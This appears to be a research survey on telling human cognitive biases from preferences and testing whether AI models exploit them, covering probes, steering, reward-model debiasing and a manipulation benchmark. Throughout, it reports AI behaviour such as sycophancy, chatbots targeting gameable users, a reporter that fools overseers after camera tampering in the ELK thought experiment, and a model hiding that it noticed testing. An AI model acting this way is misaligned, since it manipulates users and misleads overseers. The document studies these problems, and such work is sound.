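Suppose $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.3, so the user misses one success in ten and mistakes three failures in ten for successes. If the two kinds of video really succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time, the perceived rates are

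$$0.9(0.8)+0.3(0.2)=0.78, \qquad 0.9(0.4)+0.3(0.6)=0.54$$

An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs as this person, but whose two kinds of video really succeed 78 and 54 percent of the time, would produce any given sequence of choices with exactly the same probability, however long the sequence. Both users have the same chance of picking a given kind first. Whichever kind they pick, they have the same chance of perceiving a success, and they update their beliefs identically after the same perceived outcome. The same reasoning then applies to each later choice.

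Many other users fit the same choices:

| User | $u$ | $v$ | True success rates | Perceived success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives outcomes correctly | 1 | 0 | 78% and 54% | 78% and 54% |
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80% and 40% | 78% and 54% |
| Mistakes half of all failures for successes | 1 | 0.5 | 56% and 8% | 78% and 54% |
| Usually gets outcomes backward | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20% and 60% | 78% and 54% |

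The first three users come to favor the better kind of video, and the bias mainly affects how quickly they do so. The last user comes to favor the worse kind, which succeeds a third as often. An observer who sees only choices can't tell which of the four users made them.

Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell a biased user from the matching unbiased one, from their choices alone, more accurately than by guessing. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user were right 50.0 percent of the time.

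Someone who is merely inexperienced is easier to understand. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a person who is still finding out which movies they like. If the person's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero, an observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but still may not learn how much the person values the other options. This result doesn't cover the user who gets outcomes backward, because their losses don't shrink with experience.

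### Forced failures

An observer who can change outcomes may learn more than one who only watches. Biechy and colleagues show this for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, the user perceives every success correctly, but the more a user trusts an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. If the user expects an option to succeed at rate $m$, the probability that they notice a failure is at most

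$$C(1-m)^k$$

where $C$ is positive and $k$ is greater than 1. This bias can trap people. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 percent of the time.

The observer exposes the bias by making a trusted option fail repeatedly. Suppose the user initially expects the option to succeed 83 percent of the time, as if they had seen it succeed five times and fail once. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects success 5 times in 22, or 23 percent of the time, and will probably switch to another option. A user who perceived every failure as a success expects success 21 times in 22, or 95 percent of the time, and will probably stay.

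In the simulations, the observer correctly identified 95 percent of users after about 16 rounds of forcing them to use the option and making it fail. A gentler version, which let users choose freely and made the option fail whenever they picked it, took about 27 rounds. But unbiased users soon gave up on the option, so they experienced only 9.6 forced failures on average.

These results depend on an extreme bias. With the values used in that test ($C$ of 0.01 and $k$ of 2), the user at first notices fewer than 3 failures in 10,000. When the researchers raised $C$ to 4, so that the user at first noticed about one failure in nine, the gentler test did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. Real people may notice far more. Biechy and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the user, but did not test any people. Even when the model was most biased, it reported success after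 only 35 percent of failures.

Forced failures sometimes also reveal nothing about a fixed misperception, one that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. Suppose a user misses one success in ten but always recognizes a failure, so $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0. This user and the matching unbiased user both perceive a forced failure as a failure, so they continue to act alike after any number of forced failures. Forced successes could in principle distinguish the two users, because the biased user would miss a tenth of them.

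If $v$ is above zero, as in the tutorial example, forced failures affect the two users differently. The biased user would mistake about 5 of 16 forced failures for successes, while the unbiased user would mistake none. But both might still switch to the other kind of video, since the biased user's estimate would fall toward 30 percent and the alternative seems to succeed 54 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work best here.

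They prove that observing choices alone cannot detect fixed misperception, and that forcing failures can detect confirmation bias. But they leave open whether observation alone could also detect confirmation bias, so they have not shown that forcing failures can expose a bias that observation cannot.

### Evidence that can distinguish bias from preference

These theorems are about detecting a bias in a person, which is one step in showing that a model exploits it. A user may have a strong confirmation bias that doesn't affect how a feed ranks posts. But an investigator can show exploitation without working out everything a person wants, because the definition concerns only how people respond to a particular feature.

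Knowing the true outcomes makes a bias much easier to detect. If the observer knows that the tutorials succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time, the user with perceived rates of 78 and 54 percent no longer looks unbiased. This user perceives a smaller gap between the two kinds and so takes longer to settle on the better one. By the standard long-run formula for Thompson sampling, the biased user tries the worse kind about 2.7 times as often as an unbiased user would. The observer still has to assume that people learn this way, because someone who likes variety might also keep going back to the worse videos.

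*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which records of real decisions can reveal systematic mistakes. One application is to judges who decide whether to release people before trial. Courts later learn whether released defendants commit misconduct, such as failing to return for a hearing. These outcomes alone can't show whether a judge predicted badly, because the judge may be more lenient than others or know something that isn't in the records. Rambachan therefore adds assumptions about judges' preferences and information. The resulting estimate, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, is that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

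A similar approach could work for a chatbot's factual answers, because an investigator can check whether the answers users approved were correct. It is harder to apply to a feed, because no later event shows whether an evening of scrolling was worth it.

For a feed, the investigator might instead ask people what they want. If someone says they want to stop at eleven and regularly scrolls until two, the difference is some evidence of a bias. Stated goals can also serve as the known rewards in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. An investigator could learn how a person falls short of their stated goals in a few tasks, then use that to infer what they want in others. But this works only if the bias is the same across tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it probably differs. People may also misstate their goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions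 can change what people say about their values.

Experiments can test considered judgment more directly, as studies of quick and deliberate choice try to do. For the tutorials, an experimenter could quiz users after each video and later show a random half of them an accurate tally of their own results, which would contain only outcomes they had already experienced. If users who saw the tally switched to the other kind of video, their earlier choices probably came from misperceiving or forgetting those outcomes. The user who gets outcomes backward would have a clear reason to switch, but the user in the main example wouldn't, because they already favor the better kind. That second user's bias would be real but would hardly affect their eventual choice.

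Data from many users might reduce the need for experiments. Biechy and colleagues suggest that if many people face the same options, a platform might infer the options' true success rates from everyone's choices, then intervene only with the few users it can't classify. This also requires an assumption, because a whole population could share a bias. If the success rates could be anything, a biased population can make the same choices as an unbiased one whose options have different success rates.

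### The ethics of making things fail

Forcing failures means deliberately giving people bad outcomes and hiding the cause. Users who were never biased also lose something that worked for them. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in a real product, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend testing only people who have consented, when little is at stake and participants can check the evidence.

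Consent makes the results harder to interpret, because participants who know that some failures are fake have good reason to ignore failures and may look biased when they are being sensible. Even a participant who suspects nothing may be right to stay with an option that has worked for years. Others may abandon the option because they are annoyed, and a biased person who did so would look like someone who had learned from the evidence. Biechy and colleagues call for randomized controls to separate changes in belief from fatigue, annoyance and distrust.

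The results could also help a company exploit people, because users who keep choosing something after it fails them can be sold a bad product repeatedly. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues had to learn which users were gameable, whereas these results would identify them in advance. A company that runs these tests should therefore keep the results out of the data it uses to train or personalize its models.

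For some products, a company could study failures that happen anyway instead of causing them deliberately. If something works 80 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will fail five times in a row for about one user in 3,000. A large platform that records failures could compare these users with others who had better luck.

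## What it means for a model to rely on a feature or on a person's reasoning

Researchers can find out what a model depends on more easily than what a person wants, because they can rerun a model as often as they like but can't rerun a person's evening with one post removed from their feed. If they have a copy of the model, they can also read and alter every number it computes. However, every method of finding out what a model depends on can give misleading results.

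A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change the model's output. A correlation between the feature and the output isn't enough. Reliance is the first of the four conditions for exploitation.

### Editing the input

The most direct test follows the definition. A researcher takes an input, writes a second version that differs only in the feature, runs the model on both and compares the outputs. Varying two features at once shows how much each contributes. In this invented example, a reward model scores four answers to the same math problem:

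| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 1.6 |

This reward model adds 1.0 point if an answer is correct, and it adds 0.6 points for length whether or not the answer is correct. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that raters will choose the longer version of an answer 65 percent of the time. A short correct answer scores only 0.4 points higher than a long wrong one, so the model predicts that raters will choose the correct answer 60 percent of the time.

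Comparing the scores of ordinary, unedited answers could overstate the effect of length. Suppose 80 percent of the long answers in a collection are correct, compared with 20 percent of the short ones. The long answers then average 2.4 points and the short ones 1.2. This gap is twice the true effect of length, because half of it comes from the difference in correctness.

The effect of one feature can depend on another. If the long wrong answer had scored 2.2, length would add 0.6 points to correct answers and 1.2 to wrong ones, enough for the long wrong answer to outscore the short correct one. The average effect of length, 0.9 points, would hide this.

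Researchers test for sycophancy in a similar way. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief, so agreement that would have occurred anyway doesn't count. It compares a model's preferences with and without that statement. *Pander Score* (2026) instead measures how much a response's support for a claim rises as the user's question implies more support for it. A slope near zero means that the user's stance makes little difference, and a negative slope means that the response's support tends to fall as the user's rises.

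Rewriting a text to change one feature tends to change others, so simple estimates of that feature's effect can be badly biased, as Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. For example, a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also add a worked check or a more confident tone, and the effects of these changes are then wrongly attributed to length. Lengthening answers in several ways, such as with filler, repetition or extra steps, makes this mistake easier to spot. An edit can also make a text so odd that the response of the model being tested reveals little about how it treats ordinary inputs.

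### From the model's score to the rater's mind

The table shows that length raises the reward model's score, but it contains nothing about people. A claim of exploitation requires evidence that the feature affects the model's output and that it affects people's responses through a bias. Even a complete account of the reward model's workings would establish only the first. The model could have learned to score long answers higher from raters who were fooled by them, from raters who valued thoroughness, or from labels supplied by another AI system.

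Whether length works on people through a bias is a fact about people, so it takes an experiment on people to find out. Researchers could show raters the same edited answers, giving some of them one minute per comparison and others half an hour and the means to check. Each comparison would pair the short and long versions of an answer that are equally correct. Some possible results are:

| Hurried raters choosing the longer version | Unhurried raters choosing it | Plausible explanations |
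|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | A bias that time corrects, or missing information |
| 65% | 65% | A considered preference for length, or a bias that time doesn't correct |
| 50% | 50% | A fault in the reward model or its training data |

Extra time lets raters gather facts as well as reconsider a first impression, so a drop from 65 to 50 percent could have either cause. A third group could get one minute and a note saying that both versions reach the same correct answer. If these raters still favored the longer version, their preference could not be due to uncertainty about which answer was correct.

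The two tests have to use identical edits. If researchers pad answers with filler when testing the reward model but with extra examples when testing the raters, they have measured the effects of two different features, and the results don't show that the model and the raters respond to the same one.

### Reading a property from internal activity

Edited inputs and human experiments can show that a chatbot pads its answers and that the padding misleads readers. They reveal less about how the chatbot comes to do this, which may be through a fixed habit or by predicting how the reader will react. To find out, researchers look inside the model.

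As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. To build one, researchers record the model's activity on texts whose labels they know and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the labels. They then test the probe on new texts.

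*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to test whether a chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, internally represents its user. It trained the probes on synthetic conversations to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users mentioned such traits at the start of a conversation. At the end of the conversation, probes on a Llama model could still recover the traits with over 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy dropped to 67 percent for age in an OLMo model.

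A probe can succeed just because the wording gives the answer away. If a user mentions homework and bedtime, a count of the words would suggest a child, and the probe's success wouldn't show that the model had worked out anything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging each probe against two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as word counts, and the ceiling is the best score obtainable from everything the model received. The useful figure is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

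$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the property that each predicts. A probe score of 0.6 covers 83 percent of the distance from floor to ceiling if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, but only 20 percent if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.8. Garg re-examined the dashboard's probes and found that surface wording alone predicted users' traits about as accurately as the probes did. The chatbot may still represent its users' traits, but those probes are poor evidence that it does.

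A probe's performance also depends on its training examples. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that contained explicit cues to the user's traits. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be in a different layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

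### Changing internal activity

A probe may also read a property that the model has computed but doesn't use. To check whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing. Researchers can add a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers (steering), remove one (ablation), or copy in activity from another input (patching).

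In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the framing behind the realization effect, a human bias in which people take more risk after a loss that is still on paper and less after one they have settled. They wrote 756 matched pairs of prompts about open and closed outcomes, averaged the activity of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction also distinguished open from closed outcomes in new prompts.

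They then added the direction at several strengths while the model chose how much to wager and how much risk to take. The property was readable, but changing it along this direction did not change the decisions. The median change in both choices was zero at every strength, and steering the opposite way did not have the opposite effect.

The model may still use information about whether a loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett steered a similar direction while asking the model directly whether each outcome was open or closed, and the share it called closed rose only from 14 to 20 percent. Since steering hardly changed even the explicit answer, steering this direction may be a poor way to change the information the model uses. Steering can also disrupt the format of a response. The task called for exactly two numbers, but many responses contained more or fewer, so they repeated the analysis using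 only the responses with two.

Removing a direction can refute a plausible explanation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model that, at one point in its training, chose correctly between two options only 31.7 percent of the time, worse than guessing. One possible cause was a direction that encoded whether a name had already appeared in the text. If that direction had caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell to 29.0 percent, and to 23.0 percent when the researchers subtracted four times as much.

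Adding a direction tests whether it can control a model's output, while removing it tests whether the output depends on it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably switched the language models wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the language. The direction was therefore sufficient to control the language in those tests, but it was not the only way the models could produce it. Similarly, a chatbot might keep padding its answers after researchers removed a direction for length.

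Results from one model may not hold for another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions that could be used to read a concept's broader category in all four models it tested. These directions also influenced the words that two Llama models predicted, but they often had little influence in Qwen3 14B.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution

Researchers have to choose a property before training a probe to find it, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a list of thousands, and to rebuild the original activity from them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

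A feature may not respond to everything its label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether those texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The problem was worse in larger autoencoders. A feature that researchers have labeled "flattery" may therefore stay inactive on many flattering texts. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, features with similar activating examples can also have different effects on what a model does.

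With thousands of features, researchers often estimate effects instead of testing each one. Attribution is such an estimate. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. In the version defined by Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the estimated effect of an intervention is

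$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)]$$

where $h$ is the internal activity, $F$ is the output, $\nabla F$ is its gradient and $\Delta$ is the change the intervention makes. If a feature has an activity of 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit, removing the feature should lower the output by about 0.6. The estimate can fail for large changes, because the gradient describes only small ones. If a reward model's score has leveled off because an answer already looks thorough, the gradient for length will be near zero, although deleting most of the answer would lower the score a lot.

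Guo and colleagues compared attribution with predictions from probes in four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder. When removing a single feature had any effect, attribution predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probes did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probes did poorly partly because they read only the last position in the text, so they predicted no change for features active only earlier.

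They also prove a result similar to the one about observed choices. Records of a model's activity and outputs on natural inputs aren't enough to determine what would happen if someone pushed the activity in a direction in which it never naturally varies. Two models could have identical records and respond to the push in opposite ways. Researchers with access to the model can avoid this problem by computing the gradient or carrying out the push.

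Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined these methods on a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and the probe still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, removed different sets of 16, and counted how often the model's answer changed between "true" and "false":

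| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's readings | 17.6% |
| Features that ranked high on both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| Features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The truth direction influenced the answers, but selecting its important parts from the probe's weights alone would mostly have identified the wrong ones. A feature's alignment with the probe shows how much it would affect the probe if it were active, and some closely aligned features are rarely active.

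The gradient's poor performance seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. This is probably because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the size of the gradient alone, whereas attribution multiplies the gradient by how much removing the feature would change its activation. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, however large its gradient. Tiwari and colleagues studied one layer of one model, so their percentages may not hold elsewhere.

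### A prediction of the reader or a habit that paid off

A chatbot could come to exploit hurried readers in two ways. In represented dependence, it predicts from the conversation how the reader will judge a possible answer, and uses that prediction in deciding what to write. In selected dependence, training has made padding more common because padded answers scored well, but nothing in the chatbot corresponds to a reader. Similarly, moths with bark-colored wings benefit from the limits of birds' eyesight without containing any information about birds' eyes.

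Represented and selected dependence can both meet the definition of exploitation, which doesn't specify what happens inside the model, but they lead to different behavior in new situations. A chatbot with a habit of padding its answers will pad them for patient experts and hurried novices alike. A chatbot that predicts its reader's judgment can change tactics to suit the reader, and may find tactics that no rater encountered during training.

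The best-known account of represented dependence is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would lose the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict that video, the system must in some sense represent the fact that the tampering will happen.

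The designers therefore train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases in which people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" converts the system's information about the diamond into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They agree in every simple case, but after successful tampering the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

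If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside, since the problem they study arises even with perfect labels. But labeling mistakes are the main case for exploitation, because a cognitive bias produces mistakes in a pattern that a model can learn to predict.

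Rewarding or penalizing a general property of the reporter doesn't obviously solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the video, which makes its answers vary more without making them more truthful.

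These are arguments about what training could produce, not findings about existing models. Simulating a rater also seems unnecessary for a bias as simple as a preference for length, because the rule "add 0.6 points for length" reproduces the raters' mistake with almost no computation. Representing the reader should help mainly when a tactic works on some people and backfires on others, as with the gameable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

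Models have information about their users that can drive their behavior. After each of many conversations, Holmov and colleagues asked three language models multiple-choice questions about 13 of the user's traits, such as education and intent. They then trained two small add-ons until a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation gave the same answers about the user as the original. One add-on compressed the original's activity into 128 numbers, and the other inserted those numbers into the copy.

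The researchers could then alter the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an alteration aimed at one trait changed the model's answers about that trait 78 percent of the time. Steering the uncompressed activity changed them 21 percent of the time, and a random alteration 13 percent. Altering the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. In the Llama model, however, alterations aimed at one trait also changed 37 percent of answers about other traits, so some of an alteration's effects may come from those traits.

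A chatbot can also represent who the user is without predicting how the user will judge an answer. It might infer that the user is a novice and pad its answer because it learned to pad answers for novices. To establish represented dependence, researchers would have to find the predicted judgment in the model, change only that, and see whether the chatbot's answer changed.

Probes are better suited to finding represented dependence than selected dependence. A probe needs a property that varies across inputs and activity that varies with it. A predicted judgment would meet this requirement, since it would be high for some answers and low for others. With selected dependence, training favored the habit because of the raters' bias, but that cause lies in the training history. A probe may detect from the chatbot's activity that another paragraph is coming, but not why long answers scored well.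 This might be why Wen and colleagues' probe failed, though there could be other reasons.

A probe can also seem to show that a model is predicting the reader's reaction when the model only has a habit. If readers approve of long answers, a probe trained to predict approval can succeed by detecting length. Researchers can use Garg's floor to guard against this error by checking how well length alone predicts approval.

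Researchers could also keep a question fixed and edit what the prompt tells the chatbot about the reader. One version might say that the reader is in a hurry, and another that the reader will check every claim. If the padding shrinks for the careful reader, the chatbot is using information about its readers, whereas if it stays the same, a habit is more likely. A difference still wouldn't prove that the chatbot predicts readers' judgments, because training can produce different habits for different cues.

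### Interpretability tools in late 2026

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The descriptions mention traits of the user that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

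Such a tool could find a predicted judgment that nobody had thought to train a probe for. But it is trained to produce descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activity, and this does not directly reward faithfulness. A description that mentions an easily impressed reader would therefore justify running an intervention but could not replace it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved toward research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is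 that the team now has to investigate why models have misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside them at the time. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn toward practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for turning a model's internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They also require access to that activity, which companies rarely give outsiders. An outside investigator who suspects a commercial chatbot of exploiting its users will therefore usually have to rely on edited inputs and experiments on people.

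## Searching training data, reward models and outputs for exploited biases

Editing answers and showing them to raters tests one feature at a time, so researchers first need to know which features are worth testing. They look for candidates in the labels people gave, in the reward models trained on those labels and in what chatbots write. Some methods start from a list of known biases, while others work without one and can find preferences that nobody thought to look for.

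### Tracing a known bias to particular labels

If a reward model favors long answers, some of its training labels probably taught it to. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried to find such labels. They began with a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels they trusted. They then estimated how the model's loss on that set would change if training gave a particular label $d$ slightly more weight:

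$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the model's loss on the label, $L_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on the validation set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss around the fitted parameters. A positive score means the label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted choices. The formula is an approximation, but it avoids retraining the model once for every label.

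Min and colleagues created their own ground truth by planting biased labels in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one version, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17 percent to favor responses that language models had rated as more sycophantic. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred a short, helpful response. The one for sycophancy contained 171 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and objective.

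They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That is good enough to rank labels for inspection but not to delete them automatically. For example, an AUC of about 0.80 is consistent with a detector that catches 80 percent of the flipped length labels and wrongly flags 35 percent of the others. Such a detector would flag some 5,700 labels, of which only one in seven would be flipped.

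The researchers also applied the length detector to the original human labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method therefore finds bad labels much faster than random checking, but the review doesn't show that length caused the mistakes.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. The trusted comparisons don't have to target a named bias. In a simulation, Min and colleagues used an expert's choices as the validation set and adjusted a non-expert's priorities according to which labels helped or hurt. The non-expert's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 percent. Comparisons that raters had made slowly and with good information could also serve as the validation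 set.

### Giving suspicious choices less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model as the detector. For each comparison, it estimates the probability $d$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra factor $c$, which is small when $d$ is large:

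$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-d)}}$$

The researchers tune the threshold $\theta$ and steepness $k$. With $\theta$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a choice with a 20 percent probability of bias gets a $c$ of 0.95, and one with an 80 percent probability gets 0.05. If the two answers in each choice currently have equal scores, the second choice pushes their scores apart a twentieth as hard as the first.

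The detector evaluates the rater's choice as well as the question. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps full weight, which would not happen if the method discarded tricky questions.

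For ground truth, Horter and colleagues used two sets of test questions. BRU has 205 questions with known answers, covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 test cases, covering 30 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between an unbiased answer and one that fits the bias, then generated labels that favored the biased answer three to one.

On CogBias, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training. Ordinary training on the biased labels reduced that to about 1.8 percent, so the model nearly always gave the biased answer, although the labels favored it only three to one. With the adjusted weights, the model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time. On BRU, it did so 49.2 percent of the time with the adjusted weights and about 9 to 10 percent without them, but that test had only 21 questions.

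The gains depended on whether the detector could recognize the bias. For the 21 CogBias types on which it was more than 85 percent accurate, the adjusted training improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was less than 55 percent accurate, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse the detector's classifications where it was systematically wrong. This correction would be harder to make with real preference data, which aren't sorted by type of bias.

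No people supplied the labels, and textbook questions have a standard for the right answer that most human comparisons lack. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule a person's choice risks paternalism. The risk is small for the Linda problem, where probability theory gives the answer, but considerable if the detector treats a liking for warm or detailed answers as a bias.

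### Altering the reward model

A developer can also remove an unwanted preference from the finished reward model without changing the labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, did this for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses, each pair giving the same content with and without formatting, and checked 50 by hand. The pairs serve as ground truth because any difference in score within a pair must come from the formatting.

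Using existing sparse autoencoders, they found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. They set these features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. They tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 with RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. These are the average accuracies across the six models:

| Which answer has the better formatting | Before | After |
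|---|---|---|
| The correct one ("Easy") | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither ("Normal") | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The incorrect one ("Hard") | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The drop on the Easy comparisons is partly a sign of success, since the models had been getting some of them right because of formatting. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from about 42 points to 30, so most of the influence of style remained. The remaining influence may come from formatting that the ten features don't capture or from other differences in style.

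Removing features from a reward model can also overcorrect its bias. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in one reward model and removed them from another, Tulu. Its accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on Hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer has the better formatting, but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on Easy ones, so Tulu became more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones.

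Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, cover a longer list that includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. They edit only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies its internal activity by a list of weights $w$ to produce the score. For each attribute, they use measurements such as word counts, along with rewritten answers, to find a direction $C$ in the activity that varies with the attribute. They then shrink the weights along that direction:

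$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the score's entire dependence on that direction. The researchers choose $\lambda$ separately for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference data hardly falls. For a new dataset, the method selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without using labels for which responses people preferred.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench and from 67.0 to 73.9 percent on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. It also raised accuracy from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on a set of style conflicts built from Chatbot Arena votes. This last set treats the human votes as the correct answers, so the edited models agreed with people more often. In those cases, the edits corrected the models' mistakes about people's preferences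 rather than a bias in people.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small chatbots with the original and edited versions of one reward model. With the original version, Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, and its score for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. With the edited version, the figures were 285 words and 0.58. Both chatbots became more sycophantic with the original reward model and less so with the edited one, and the edits caused no meaningful loss of quality. Unlike the word counts, the scores for verbosity, sycophancy and quality depend on the judgment of one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.

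### Scoring conversations for manipulation

Yue and colleagues built the CogManip benchmark to look for manipulation in conversations rather than in the training data or the reward model. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, shopping, life plans, civic issues and decisions where the rules are unclear. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also acted as the judge. It read each tested model's stated reasoning and replies, and scored each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10.

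Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of 150. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common strategies, and outright denial of facts never appeared.

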